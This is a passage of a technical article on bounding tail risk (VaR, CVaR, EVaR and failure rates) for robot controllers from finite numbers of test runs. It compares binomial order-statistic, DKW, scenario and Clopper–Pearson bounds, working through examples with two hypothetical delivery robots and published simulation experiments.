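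For n = 100 and α = 0.05, the sum is 0.006 for r = 0, 0.037 for r = 1 and 0.118 for r = 2. At δ = 0.05 the tester may therefore use the second-largest cost but not the third-largest. For a continuous cost distribution these sums are the exact error probabilities, so no lower-ranked cost would keep the error probability within δ. The second-largest cost leaves it 1.3 percentage points below δ. A tester could close this gap by choosing at random, using the third-largest cost about one time in six and the second-largest otherwise. Vincent and colleagues mention that such a randomised bound has existed since 2005, but prefer the fixed rule because it is simpler. A safety verdict that depends on a random choice would also be hard to defend.

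Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, calculated the benefit of the extra runs. Their table shows how far the 95% confidence bound overshoots the true quantile on average when costs follow a standard normal distribution.

| Cost used as the bound | Runs for α = 0.05 | Overshoot | Runs for α = 0.01 | Overshoot |
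|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 59 | 41% | 299 | 24% |
| Second-largest | 93 | 29% | 473 | 17% |
| Third-largest | 124 | 24% | 628 | 14% |
| Fourth-largest | 153 | 21% | 773 | 12% |
| Fifth-largest | 181 | 19% | 913 | 11% |

The gain shrinks with each step. Hallee and Metzroth recommended the fourth-largest cost, with 153 runs, for the reactor safety calculations at their laboratory.

The effect on robot A is larger. With 1,000 runs and α = δ = 0.05, the rule uses the 39th-largest cost. About 30 runs have costs above 0.2, so the 39th-largest is exactly 0.2, the true VaR, in about 94% of tests. The largest cost would almost certainly be 1.0.

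The tester must fix r before seeing the costs. A tester who discards two collisions as flukes after seeing the results is using a different procedure, and the binomial sum does not give that procedure's error rate.

### Why the DKW inequality gives a looser bound

Several papers, including work by Cleaveland and colleagues on neural-network controllers, bound VaR with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, the observed fraction of runs at or below a given cost overstates the true probability by no more than g = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), at every cost simultaneously. The tester then bounds VaR by the smallest observed cost for which at least a fraction 1 − α + g of runs fall at or below it.

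With 100 runs and δ = 0.05, g is 0.122. For α = 0.05, the required fraction of runs is then 1.072. This is impossible because a fraction can't exceed 1, so the DKW method gives no bound, while the binomial rule gives the second-largest observed cost as the bound. A DKW bound needs g ≤ α, or n ≥ ln(1/δ)/(2α²). At 95% confidence, this means 600 runs for α = 0.05 and 14,979 for α = 0.01, compared with 59 and 299 for the binomial rule.

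The DKW inequality is weaker here because it bounds the whole distribution with a single margin, which is more than a VaR bound requires. That margin must be wide enough for the middle of the distribution, where observed fractions fluctuate most. With 100 runs, the standard deviation of an observed fraction is 0.05 where the true probability is 0.5, but only 0.022 where it is 0.95. The binomial rule applies to a single point of the distribution, so it can use the smaller fluctuation there. Bounding CVaR, the average of the tail, requires bounding many quantiles at once, so the DKW inequality is worth using for CVaR despite its wider margin.

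Vincent and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated two-legged runner, with 100 runs, α = 0.3 and δ = 0.2. The binomial rule uses the 75th-smallest cost as its bound, the DKW method uses the 79th, and the scenario bound uses the 100th. Over 1,000 repetitions, all the methods achieved their stated confidence, and the binomial rule gave the lowest bounds. Vincent and colleagues do not claim to have discovered the rule, which statisticians have had since 1945, though many people who bound risk from samples seem not to know it.

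### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction, a method for putting error margins around a model's predictions, also uses an order statistic. Its threshold is the k-th smallest of n calibration scores, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up, and it guarantees that a new score exceeds this threshold with probability at most α. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains that the share of future scores a threshold covers varies between calibration sets according to a beta distribution, and that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution. For n = 100 and α = 0.05, the method picks the fifth-largest score, which for continuous scores lies below the true VaR in 44% of calibration sets. A stricter version also limits the probability of drawing a calibration set whose threshold covers too few future scores, which leads back to the binomial rule.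 *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) derives both versions from a scenario problem with one unknown and r discarded samples. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) proves that the stricter version and scenario optimisation with discarding give identical results when their parameters match.

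### Counting failures

Many tests record only whether a run failed. The quantity to bound is then the failure rate q, and the data are the number of runs n and the number of failures k. The one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound is the highest failure rate at which a result as good as the observed one would still be reasonably likely:

q̄ = the largest q′ for which P(at most k failures in n runs, at failure rate q′) ≥ δ

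The bound falls below the true failure rate q only if the tester sees so few failures that, at rate q, the probability of seeing that many or fewer is less than δ. If k is the largest such count, the bound is wrong only when the tester sees k or fewer failures, which happens with probability less than δ. This reasoning works for any value of q, so this guarantee holds for every system.

With 100 runs and δ = 0.05, the bounds are:

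| Failures in 100 runs | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.95% |
| 1 | 4.66% |
| 2 | 6.16% |
| 3 | 7.57% |
| 5 | 10.2% |
| 10 | 16.4% |

The tester can therefore show that the failure rate is at most 5% if no more than one of 100 runs fails. This limit matches the use of the second-largest cost in the rule for VaR, because a system exceeds a given cost in at most 5% of runs exactly when its VaR at α = 0.05 is no higher than that cost. Vincent and colleagues point out that a tester can check such a requirement by either method.

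The probability that n runs produce no failures is (1 − q′)^n, and setting it equal to δ gives q̄ = 1 − δ^(1/n). For large n this is close to ln(1/δ)/n. At 95% confidence, δ = 0.05 and ln(1/δ) = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/n, which doctors call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the example of a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds without monitors. If none of the first 100 patients has a cardiac arrest, the rate could still be as high as 3%.

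The usual textbook interval adds a multiple of the estimated standard error to the observed rate, which would put the upper limit for those 100 patients at zero. Vincent and colleagues list this interval among several that do not guarantee their stated confidence. The Clopper–Pearson bound does guarantee its stated confidence, and no bound without randomisation improves on it.

Suppose robots A and B fail when they touch someone. A test of 100 runs always gives robot B a bound of 2.95%, and it gives robot A the same bound in the 37% of tests with no contact. Robot A's contact rate is below 2.95%, the lowest bound that 100 runs can produce, so the bound is always correct for robot A but can't show how low its rate is.

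In the Robotarium experiment, Akella and colleagues found that all 50 of their bounds were correct, which they considered consistent with the predicted error rate of one in a million. By the rule of three, 50 successes show only that the error rate is below about 6%, at 95% confidence. The one-in-a-million figure depends on the proof and on the runs being independent.

### From a bound to an acceptance test

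When a tester compares such a bound with a pass mark, an unsafe system has at most a probability δ of passing, however few runs there are. More runs raise the chance that a safe system passes. In the next table, the pass mark is a failure rate of 5% and δ is 0.05. Each column gives the chance of passing a test that allows as many failures as the Clopper–Pearson bound permits.

| True failure rate | 59 runs, no failure allowed | 181 runs, up to 4 failures | 1,000 runs, up to 38 failures |
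|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| 3% | 17% | 37% | 94% |
| 2% | 30% | 70% | over 99% |
| 1% | 55% | 96% | over 99% |

A system that fails in 3% of runs meets the requirement, but the shortest test, which takes 59 runs, rejects it five times out of six. This applies to robots A and B if a failure is any cost above 0.2. To pass the test nine times out of ten, a system needs a failure rate below 0.18%, which is 28 times lower than the requirement allows. A company that uses the fewest permitted runs saves testing time, but it has to either build a much safer robot or accept that good designs will often fail the test.

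The tester must also fix the number of runs in advance. Suppose a company does 59 runs, sees one failure, and adds 34 more runs to try to pass the 93-run test, which allows one failure. A system with a failure rate of 5% then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 4.8% to 7.5%, above the permitted δ.

Vincent and colleagues tested the acceptance rule on the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. A run succeeded if the robot's torso height stayed between 0.5 and 1 throughout, and the requirement was a success rate of at least 0.7, with δ = 0.2. With n = 10 runs, the rule accepts a controller that fails at most once. They generated 20 controllers, each a fixed sequence of randomly chosen actions, so that some would meet the requirement and others would not. They repeated the ten-run test 1,000 times for each controller, with new random starting states each time,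 and recorded how often it passed. They used 1,000 separate runs to estimate each controller's actual success rate.

The measured pass rates agreed closely with the binomial calculation. Each controller with a success rate below 0.7 passed the test in fewer than 20% of repetitions. At exactly 0.7, the calculated pass rate is 15%. It is not closer to 20% because the number of failures allowed in ten runs must be whole, and allowing two instead of one would raise the pass rate to 38%.

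Ten runs are too few to reliably separate good controllers from bad ones. By the same calculation, a controller that succeeds 75% of the time passes the test only 24% of the time, and one that succeeds 90% of the time passes 74% of the time. Vincent and colleagues also plotted the theoretical curves for 50, 100 and 500 runs, which approach a sharp step at a success rate of 70% as the number of runs grows. With 500 runs, the controller that succeeds 75% of the time passes about 94% of the time.

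The experiment checks the arithmetic with independent runs from one fixed distribution, as the theory assumes. Because it only counts failures, it treats a slight dip of the torso the same as a complete fall. The order-statistic bound on VaR accounts for the size of the cost, but only at one point of the distribution. Bounding the average severity of the tail requires a limit on how bad a run can be, which neither method uses. *Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures*, by Akella and colleagues, supplies such a limit to extend the scenario bound to CVaR.

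## How can CVaR be bounded from a finite number of runs?

The bounds on VaR and failure rates use only the observed costs. A bound on CVaR also needs a limit M, from outside the test data, on how costly a run can be, because CVaR averages over the worst outcomes and the very worst may not occur during the test. Given M, there are two main ways to compute an upper bound from n runs. The DKW bound uses all the high costs in the sample, while the scenario bound uses only the highest. The DKW bound is better for robot A, and the scenario bound is much better for robot B for most practical values of n.

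### Why the runs alone are not enough

Suppose a robot has a hidden fault that makes it drive into traffic in one run out of 2,000, with a loss of L. The probability that a test of 100 runs contains no such run is 0.9995^100, or about 95%. If no loss is negative, the CVaR at α = 0.05 is at least 0.0005L / 0.05, which is L/100. A tester who has announced an upper bound of 3 is therefore wrong if L is above 300, and will usually have seen no run in which the fault occurred.

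VaR does not have this problem. If robot A had the fault, the share of its runs with a cost above 0.2 would rise from 3% to about 3.05%. That is still below 5%, so its VaR would stay at 0.2 however large L is.

A cleverer calculation cannot get around the difficulty. Imagine a method whose upper bound on CVaR is correct with probability at least 1 − δ for every system with non-negative costs. Suppose that for some system it gives a bound below some number c with probability greater than δ. Now add a fault to that system, with two properties:

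1. The fault is so rare that the tester still sees no faulty run and gets a bound below c with probability greater than δ.
2. The fault is so costly that the true CVaR is above c.

The method is wrong for the altered system with probability greater than δ, which contradicts the assumption. So the original system cannot exist, and a method that works for every system must return an infinite bound in at least a fraction 1 − δ of tests.

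The argument goes back to Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, who proved it for the average, which is CVaR at α = 1. They showed that a test that rarely rejects the correct average, whatever the distribution, rejects incorrect values just as rarely, so it is useless. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, treats the one-sided version for non-negative quantities, which is the case that matters for costs. Assuming that the average or the variance is finite does not help, because adding a rare fault with a finite cost leaves both finite. The tester needs a numerical bound on the tail.

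### Cost limits and clipping

The simplest such number is M, an upper limit on the cost. Sometimes M follows from the definition of the cost, as with the delivery robots, where the highest cost is 1, for contact. When the cost adds up over time, Vincent and colleagues suggest multiplying the highest possible cost of one time step by the number of steps. M need not be the exact maximum, but a smaller valid M gives a tighter bound on CVaR.

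If a cost has no natural limit, the tester can clip it by recording every cost above M as M. The bound then applies to the clipped cost. Suppose the cost is the repair bill, and one run in 1,000 ends in a fire that costs a million dollars. At α = 0.05, the fires contribute 20,000 dollars to the CVaR. If the tester clips costs at 10,000 dollars, they contribute 200 dollars. The clipped CVaR still reflects how often costs reach M, but not how far they exceed it.

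Clipping is therefore a judgement about severity, much like the choice between a plain and a squared intrusion. It does little harm if the tester doesn't care about differences above M, for example because the robot is a write-off either way, but it is much harder to defend if M was chosen just to keep the bound low.

The tester has to fix M before the runs. Setting M to the largest observed cost brings back the original problem, because faults that do not occur in the test do not affect that cost.

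### The DKW bound

*Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* (Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2019) derives a CVaR bound that requires only an upper limit on the cost. Vincent and colleagues restated the bound more simply and gave their own proof. The bound uses the same DKW gap, g = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), as the DKW bound on VaR.

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, no observed share of runs at or below a cost overstates the true probability by more than g. (This one-sided form of the inequality requires δ ≤ 0.5.)
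2. Make a pessimistic copy of the observed distribution by taking a share g from its cheapest runs and giving that share the cost M. Below M, the copy's share of runs at or below any cost is the observed share minus g, or zero if that is negative.
3. By step 1, this share is never above the true probability. Every quantile of the true distribution is therefore at most the corresponding quantile of the copy.
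4. CVaR is the average of the quantiles over the worst fraction α, so the true CVaR is at most the copy's CVaR.
5. The worst fraction α of the copy consists of the share g at cost M and the highest observed costs, which fill the remaining α − g.

The bound is then

(gM + S) / α

where S is the sum of the highest observed costs, each multiplied by its weight of 1/n. The tester adds costs from the top down until their weights reach α − g, and counts only part of the last one if necessary.

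If α = δ = 0.05 and 10,000 runs of robot A happen to match its true percentages exactly, the gap g is 0.0122. The observed costs fill the remaining 0.0378 of the tail: the 1% of runs that cost 1, the 2% that cost 0.5, and a further 0.78% that cost 0.2. The bound is (0.0122 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.0016) / 0.05 = 0.676, while the true CVaR is 0.48. With 1,000 runs the bound is 0.987, and with 100,000 it is 0.542.

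If g is larger than α, the whole tail of the pessimistic copy has the value M, and the tester has learned nothing. The minimum number of runs is therefore the same as for the DKW bound on VaR, which is 600 at α = δ = 0.05. Even then the bound is barely below M, because almost all of the tail is the share that step 2 moved there.

With more runs, the share g displaces only costs close to VaR, and for a perfectly representative sample the bound exceeds the true CVaR by

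(M − VaR) g / α

For robot A, the excess is 16g. Since g is inversely proportional to the square root of n, halving the excess takes four times as many runs. A looser cost limit increases the excess. If the tester knew only that no cost could exceed 10, the excess at 10,000 runs would be 2.4 instead of 0.196, and the bound would be 2.88.

### Is the margin worth paying?

The usual large-sample method adds 1.645 standard errors to the estimated CVaR. For robot A at 10,000 runs, this adds about 0.03, less than a sixth of the DKW margin. This smaller margin is reliable when the sample contains many of the worst events, and 10,000 runs of robot A contain about 100 contacts.

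The large-sample method is unreliable with 100 runs. Suppose the test includes no contact and two runs that cost 0.5, which is not unusual. The estimated CVaR is 0.32 and its standard error is usually 0.084, so the upper limit is 0.458, below the true 0.48. The limit is too low in nearly every test with no contact and at most two runs at 0.5. This happens about a quarter of the time, although the stated error rate is 5%. Both the estimate and its standard error are lower when a test includes no contact, so the method looks most precise when its limit is too low. The DKW bound for the same 100 runs is M = 1, which is true but uninformative.

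Thomas and Learned-Miller also provide a lower bound on CVaR, which the tester can use to show that a system is risky. The tester computes it from an optimistic version of the data, discarding the highest share g of the observed costs and averaging the next highest share α. High costs that the runs missed can only raise the true CVaR, so the lower bound doesn't require an upper limit on costs.

Together the two bounds give an idea of how many runs it takes to tell systems apart. With 10,000 representative runs each, robot A's CVaR lies between 0.31 and 0.68 and robot B's between 0.24 and 0.46. The ranges overlap, so these bounds do not establish that B is safer. It takes about 32,000 runs of each robot before the lower bound for A exceeds the upper bound for B. (Each bound holds with 95% confidence, so the comparison holds with at least 90%.)

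### The scenario bound

*Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures*, by Akella and colleagues, starts from the highest observed cost, m. As with the scenario bound on VaR, at most a fraction ε of future runs will cost more than m, with probability at least 1 − (1 − ε)^n. Those runs cost at most M and the rest cost at most m, so the average cost is at most

(1 − ε)m + εM

Akella and colleagues get from the average to CVaR with the minimisation formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev, in which CVaR is the lowest average of z + max(X − z, 0)/α over all values of z. For each z, the tester can treat this expression as a new cost and bound its average in the same way. Akella and colleagues then take the lowest of these bounds. They write the problem with two unknowns and describe it as a nonconvex optimisation over the samples.

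For CVaR, a short calculation makes the optimisation unnecessary. The two unknowns only ever appear as a product, and that product is z. The function to minimise is

z + [(1 − ε) max(m − z, 0) + ε max(M − z, 0)] / α

Below m, raising z by a small step adds that step to the first term and subtracts the step divided by α from the second, so the total falls. Between m and M, the total changes at a rate of 1 − ε/α, which is positive if ε is less than α. The minimum is therefore at z = m, and the scenario bound is

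m + (ε/α)(M − m)

The best ε is the smallest one that the runs allow, which is 1 − δ^(1/n). If ε is greater than α, the minimum moves to z = M and the bound is M.

The same bound follows from a pessimistic distribution in which the cost is m with probability 1 − ε and M with probability ε. The worst fraction α of this distribution consists of probability ε at cost M and probability α − ε at cost m, and the bound above is the average cost over that fraction.

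This second derivation also closes a gap in the published proof. Akella and colleagues prove their inequality for each fixed choice of the unknowns, then minimise over the unknowns after seeing the data. That step is not valid in general, because the lowest of many bounds that are each correct 95% of the time may be correct far less often. It is valid here because all the inequalities hold whenever at most a fraction ε of future runs exceed m.

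The reduction also shows that ε must be below α to avoid returning the cost limit M. Akella and colleagues warn that too large an ε returns M, but they recommend keeping ε below the error rate δ instead. With δ = 0.05, α = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, a tester who followed their advice would still get M. With δ = 0.000001 and α = 0.05, following it would take almost 14 million runs, when 270 are enough to bring ε below α.

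### Which bound is lower?

At α = δ = 0.05, the scenario bound requires at least 59 runs to fall below M, a tenth of what the DKW bound requires. The table gives both bounds for robot B, whose true CVaR is 0.26, again assuming that the runs match its percentages exactly.

| Runs | DKW bound | Scenario bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.713 |
| 1,000 | 0.842 | 0.342 |
| 10,000 | 0.456 | 0.304 |
| 100,000 | 0.322 | 0.300 |
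| 1,000,000 | 0.280 | 0.300 |

As the number of runs n grows, the scenario bound approaches the worst case, and the DKW bound approaches the CVaR. For robot A, the worst case is more than twice the CVaR. Its scenario bound is 1 as soon as one run ends in contact, which becomes more likely with more runs. For robot B, the worst case of 0.3 is close to the CVaR, so the DKW bound becomes tighter than the scenario bound only after about 240,000 runs.

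It is easier to compare the two bounds when both start at M and subtract something:

- DKW bound: M − (1 − g/α)(M − a)
- Scenario bound: M − (1 − ε/α)(M − m)

Here a is the average cost of the worst α − g share of observed runs. The DKW bound subtracts a multiple of a larger distance, since a is at most m. The scenario bound has the larger multiplier, because at 95% confidence ε shrinks roughly as 3/n and g only as 1.22/√n. The scenario bound tends to be tighter when the tail is compact and well below the cost limit, and the DKW bound tends to be tighter when the tail contains a few isolated disasters.

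An intermediate method sets aside the r highest costs and uses the binomial rule for VaR to limit the share of future runs above the next-highest cost. Replacing m with that cost and ε with that limit gives another valid bound on CVaR. With 1,000 runs and r = 15, the limit is 2.3%. Robot A's 16th-highest cost is 0.5 in about 95% of tests, so the bound is 0.5 + (0.023/0.05) × 0.5 = 0.73, which is much better than 0.987 or 1. For robot B, the same r gives 0.62, which is worse than 0.342.

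A tester who does not know which kind of tail to expect can compute the bound with both r = 0 and r = 15, at an error rate of δ/2 each, and report the smaller bound. The chance that either bound is wrong is then at most δ. With 1,000 runs, this typically gives about 0.75 for robot A and 0.35 for robot B, close to the bound from the better choice of r in each case. As with VaR, the tester must fix both values of r beforehand.

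### Tests on simulated robots

Vincent and colleagues checked the DKW bound on the Swimmer, a simple swimming robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The controller was a fixed plan of 20 actions. An optimiser had found it over ten rounds, generating 100 plans in each round and refitting to the best ten. The researchers clipped the total cost to between −6.5 and 2. MuJoCo was deterministic, so only the robot's starting state was random.

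With n = 100, δ = 0.2 and α = 0.3, g is 0.09. The cost limit of 2 therefore gets 30% of the weight in the average, and the 21 highest observed costs get nearly all the rest. None of the 1,000 CVaR bounds fell below the reference value, although the theory allows up to 20% of them to do so. Vincent and colleagues describe the bound as somewhat loose at 100 runs. The absence of errors also reflects this looseness, since a bound that fell below the reference value 20% of the time would be lower.

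They also compared their CVaR bound with one from Akella and colleagues and one from a paper on unbounded costs. Theirs was the lowest in this test, but they say they cannot prove this in general, and Robot B shows why.

Akella and colleagues tested the scenario bound on the same three-robot Robotarium task as in the VaR experiment. They chose α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.02, which requires 149 runs. They repeated the test 50 times and estimated the true risk from 20,000 runs. All 50 CVaR bounds lay above the estimate. This would happen 8% of the time even if each bound had a 5% chance of being wrong.

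The robots' score gives a clear example of clipping. It can never be lower than −0.1, so M = 0.1. A robot that gets no closer than 20 centimetres to its goal receives the same cost as one that stays two metres away. In an earlier test of the same task with an unclipped score, the lowest of the 50 bounds was −2.26, which the clipped score would have recorded as −0.1. (The printed formula also takes the goal margin from whichever robot is nearest to its goal. The explanation requires all three to arrive, so anyone repeating the test should use the farthest.)

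With these settings, the reduced formula is 0.8m + 0.02. The cost is the negative of the score, so if all 149 runs succeed but the lowest score is only 0.01, the CVaR bound is 0.012, which is on the unsafe side of zero. The bound falls to zero only if every run scores at least 0.025, which means the robots have to stay at least 17.5 centimetres apart rather than the required 15. The extra 2.5 centimetres allow for the 2% of runs that might be worse than any observed.

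### Bounds on EVaR

The scenario method also works for EVaR. Akella and colleagues prove it for a whole family of coherent measures, the g-entropic risk measures, which includes both CVaR and EVaR. (The g in the name is a function and has nothing to do with the DKW gap.) In each case the tester can apply the measure to the same two-cost distribution, with probability 1 − ε at m and ε at M. The EVaR bound is then

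inf over t > 0 of { ln([(1 − ε)e^(tm) + εe^(tM)] / α) / t }

In the Robotarium test, all 50 EVaR bounds held but appeared looser than the CVaR bounds. Akella and colleagues suggest that this is because EVaR is the more cautious measure. A more specific cause appears to be the exponential average in the EVaR formula. The small probability ε at the cost limit M represents unseen runs, and the average gives them so much weight that the bound mostly reflects M. For robot B, whose true EVaR is 0.287, the bound is 0.74 after 1,000 runs, 0.62 after 10,000 and still 0.54 after 100,000. The corresponding CVaR bounds are 0.342, 0.304 and 0.300.

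The DKW method's pessimistic copy is just as general, because its costs are at least as high as the true ones at every quantile. The copy therefore gives an upper bound on any measure that depends only on the cost distribution and never falls when costs rise. One batch of runs gives bounds on EVaR and on CVaR at every α that all hold simultaneously, without dividing δ among them.

### Costs without a limit

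A tester who cannot name an M may be able to assume that very high costs are rare in a precise sense. Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk*, covered two such cases, sub-Gaussian and sub-exponential costs. A cost with average μ is sub-Gaussian if, for some number σ and every t,

E[e^(t(X − μ))] ≤ e^(σ²t²/2)

This means its tail is no heavier than that of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Sub-exponential costs can have somewhat heavier tails, but they still fall off at least as fast as an exponential curve. Prashanth and Bhat later improved on these results.

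Inserting such an assumption into the definition of EVaR shows that the average over the worst fraction g of outcomes is at most μ + σ√(2 ln(1/g)). This value can replace M in the DKW bound. At 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05, it is 2.55σ above the average μ. The average is also unknown, but the same substitution at α = 1 gives an upper bound on it. Unlike a fixed M, the replacement grows as g shrinks, but so slowly that at 100,000 runs it is still only 3.33σ above the average.

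The sub-Gaussian assumption is weaker than a cost limit, since every cost within a known range is sub-Gaussian with σ equal to half the range. With that σ, the assumption is useless for robot A, because 2.55 × 0.5 is already more than 1. It helps only if the tester knows that σ is much smaller, and the tester can't learn this from the runs. By Bahadur and Savage's argument, a batch of well-behaved costs looks the same whether or not a rare disaster is possible. There is also some reason to doubt the assumption for robots. Electronic noise may well be roughly normal, but a fall or a collision is a separate kind of event, and its cost need not follow the pattern of the ordinary runs.

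If costs are heavy-tailed, the bound requires a known limit on some moment, such as E[X²] ≤ B. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the worst fraction g of runs then contributes at most √(gB) to the average, so √(gB) can replace gM in the DKW bound. Suppose the root-mean-square repair bill is at most 1,000 dollars, so B is a million. With 10,000 runs and α = 0.05, the unseen part of the tail adds about 2,200 dollars to the bound on CVaR. Halving that amount takes sixteen times as many runs, compared with four times as many under a fixed cost limit.

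### Is there a tightest bound?

Brown published the first CVaR bounds of this type in 2007, for continuous costs between two known limits. Wang and Gao refined them in 2010. For costs between 0 and M, Brown's upper bound is the estimated CVaR plus

M √(5 ln(3/δ) / (αn))

For robot A at α = δ = 0.05, this adds 0.202 at 10,000 runs, about the same as the 0.196 for the DKW bound. Robot A's costs are not continuous, but the tester can make them so by adding a tiny random amount to each. The choice of bound matters more when the tail fraction α is small, because Brown's margin grows with 1/√α and the DKW margin grows with 1/α. For robot B at α = 0.01, where the true CVaR is 0.3, Brown's bound is 0.44 after 100,000 runs and the DKW bound is 0.57.

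This agrees with Thomas and Learned-Miller's own claims. They prove that their lower bound is always tighter than Brown's, and report that their upper bound was significantly tighter in most of their experiments but may be looser in some cases. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) and *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) restate Thomas and Learned-Miller's inequalities and call them tighter than Brown's without that qualification. However, the upper bound is not always tighter when α is small.

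Anyone implementing the original paper should also read *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020). One equation in the published definition of CVaR mixed up the two ends of the distribution, but Thomas believes the expressions after it are correct.

No bound is the tightest for every system. At α = 0.01 and 100,000 runs, the scenario bound for robot B is 0.302, lower than both Brown's and the DKW bound, but a single contact in the sample would have raised it to 1. The DKW bound can also be improved, because its gap is wider than necessary in the tail. The bound of 0.73 for robot A used a narrower margin at just one point of the tail. With a band that is narrow throughout the tail, a bound could use several points together.

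## In what sense does tail risk stand in for the worst case?

Engineers in robust control want to know the worst thing a system can do, but random test runs give them a bound on CVaR instead. The argument for accepting that bound starts from a game against an adversary.

### An adversary with a limited budget

Suppose an adversary wants to raise robot A's average cost by changing the probabilities in its table. The adversary may multiply each probability by at most 1/α, which is 20 at α = 0.05, and the new probabilities must still add up to 1. The best strategy is to raise the probability of the most costly outcome as far as the limit allows, then that of the next most costly, until no probability is left to assign.

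| Cost | True probability | Largest permitted | Adversary's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 7% | 100% | 40% |
| 0 | 90% | 100% | 0% |

The new average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.48. This equals robot A's CVaR because the adversary has scaled up the worst 5% of runs to make up the whole distribution.

No other strategy does better. Write w for the factor the adversary applies to each outcome, so that w lies between 0 and 1/α and averages 1. For any number z,

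E[wX] = z + E[w(X − z)] ≤ z + E[max(X − z, 0)] / α

Rockafellar and Uryasev obtain CVaR by minimising the right-hand side over z. The inequality holds for every z, including the minimiser, so the adversary's average cannot exceed the CVaR.

This is the dual representation of CVaR. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses it to interpret CVaR as an expectation under a worst-case change to the distribution. Every coherent risk measure has a similar form, as Akella and colleagues explain in their survey, and the measures differ in which changes they allow. EVaR's adversary may choose any distribution whose relative entropy, a measure of how far it departs from the original, is at most ln(1/α). Relative entropy is the average of ln w under the new probabilities, so every choice open to CVaR's adversary stays within this limit. This is another proof that EVaR is never below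 CVaR.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) extends the game to runs of many steps. At each step the adversary may change the probabilities of what happens next, as long as the product of the factors along any complete run is at most η. The highest average cost the adversary can cause is then the CVaR at tail fraction 1/η. If η is 20, the adversary could make a wet pavement twice as likely and then a pedestrian's sudden turn ten times as likely.

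This means CVaR can also bound the average cost in real use. If no run is more than 20 times as likely in real use as in the simulator, robot A's average cost in real use is at most 0.48. CVaR doesn't give such a simple bound on the tail risk in real use.

The adversary also cannot add events that the simulator never produces, because multiplying a probability of zero by 20 still gives zero. If no child in the simulator ever runs out from behind a parked van, that event does not affect CVaR at any α, nor does it affect the worst case, defined as the highest cost with positive probability. Only an analysis that starts from what is physically possible would include it.

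### How small does α have to be?

As α shrinks, the adversary's budget grows and CVaR rises.

| α | Largest factor | CVaR of robot A | CVaR of robot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.034 | 0.023 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Robot A touches someone in 1% of runs. At α = 0.01 the adversary can make contact certain, so CVaR equals the worst case of 1.0. Robot B's CVaR reaches its worst case at a larger α, 0.03, because its worst outcome is more common. In general, CVaR equals the worst case once α is no larger than the probability of the worst outcome. For a continuous cost, where no single value has positive probability, CVaR only approaches the worst case as α approaches 0.

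A tester who knew how rare the worst outcome was could therefore choose α to match. Testers rarely know this, and a small α requires many test runs. If a robot touches someone once in ten million runs, α would have to be one in ten million, and even the scenario bound would take about 30 million runs to fall below the cost limit.

### What a CVaR limit implies for catastrophes

At ordinary values of α, a limit on CVaR still limits how often catastrophes happen. Suppose no cost is negative and the CVaR is below some severity s. Let p be the probability of a cost of s or more. If p were α or more, every run in the worst fraction α would cost at least s, and the CVaR could not be below s. All the catastrophes therefore fit inside the worst fraction α. They contribute at least ps to its total, which is α × CVaR, and the other runs contribute at least zero. So

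P(X ≥ s) ≤ α · CVaR(X) / s

For robot A and s = 1, the limit is 0.05 × 0.48 = 0.024, while the true probability of contact is 0.01. The limit is loose because the derivation assumes a value of zero for the rest of the tail, although those runs have values of at least 0.2, the VaR. Accounting for this tightens the limit to α(CVaR − VaR)/(s − VaR), or 0.0175. Using a smaller tail fraction also tightens it, and the original formula gives 0.015 at α = 0.02. At α = 0.01 that formula no longer applies, because the CVaR has reached s.

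A test gives only an upper bound on CVaR. With 10,000 representative runs of robot A, the DKW bound of 0.676 limits the probability of contact to 3.4%. Those runs contain about 100 contacts, which give a Clopper–Pearson bound of about 1.2% on the same probability. A tester who already knows which outcome is the catastrophe should therefore count how often it occurs. The CVaR limit has the advantage of covering every severity above the CVaR at once, including ones nobody thought to define before the test.

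Assigning catastrophes a huge cost does not solve this problem. Suppose contact costs 1,000 instead of 1. A CVaR of at most 0.6 would then mean contact in at most 0.003% of runs. But the cost limit M also rises to 1,000, so even if every run has a cost of 0, the scenario bound falls to 0.6 only after about 100,000 runs. By the rule of three, a tester who just counts contacts needs 100,000 runs without contact to show the same thing.

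### What no number of runs can show

59 runs are enough to bound VaR at α = δ = 0.05. They miss robot A's worst outcome with probability 0.99^59, or 55%.

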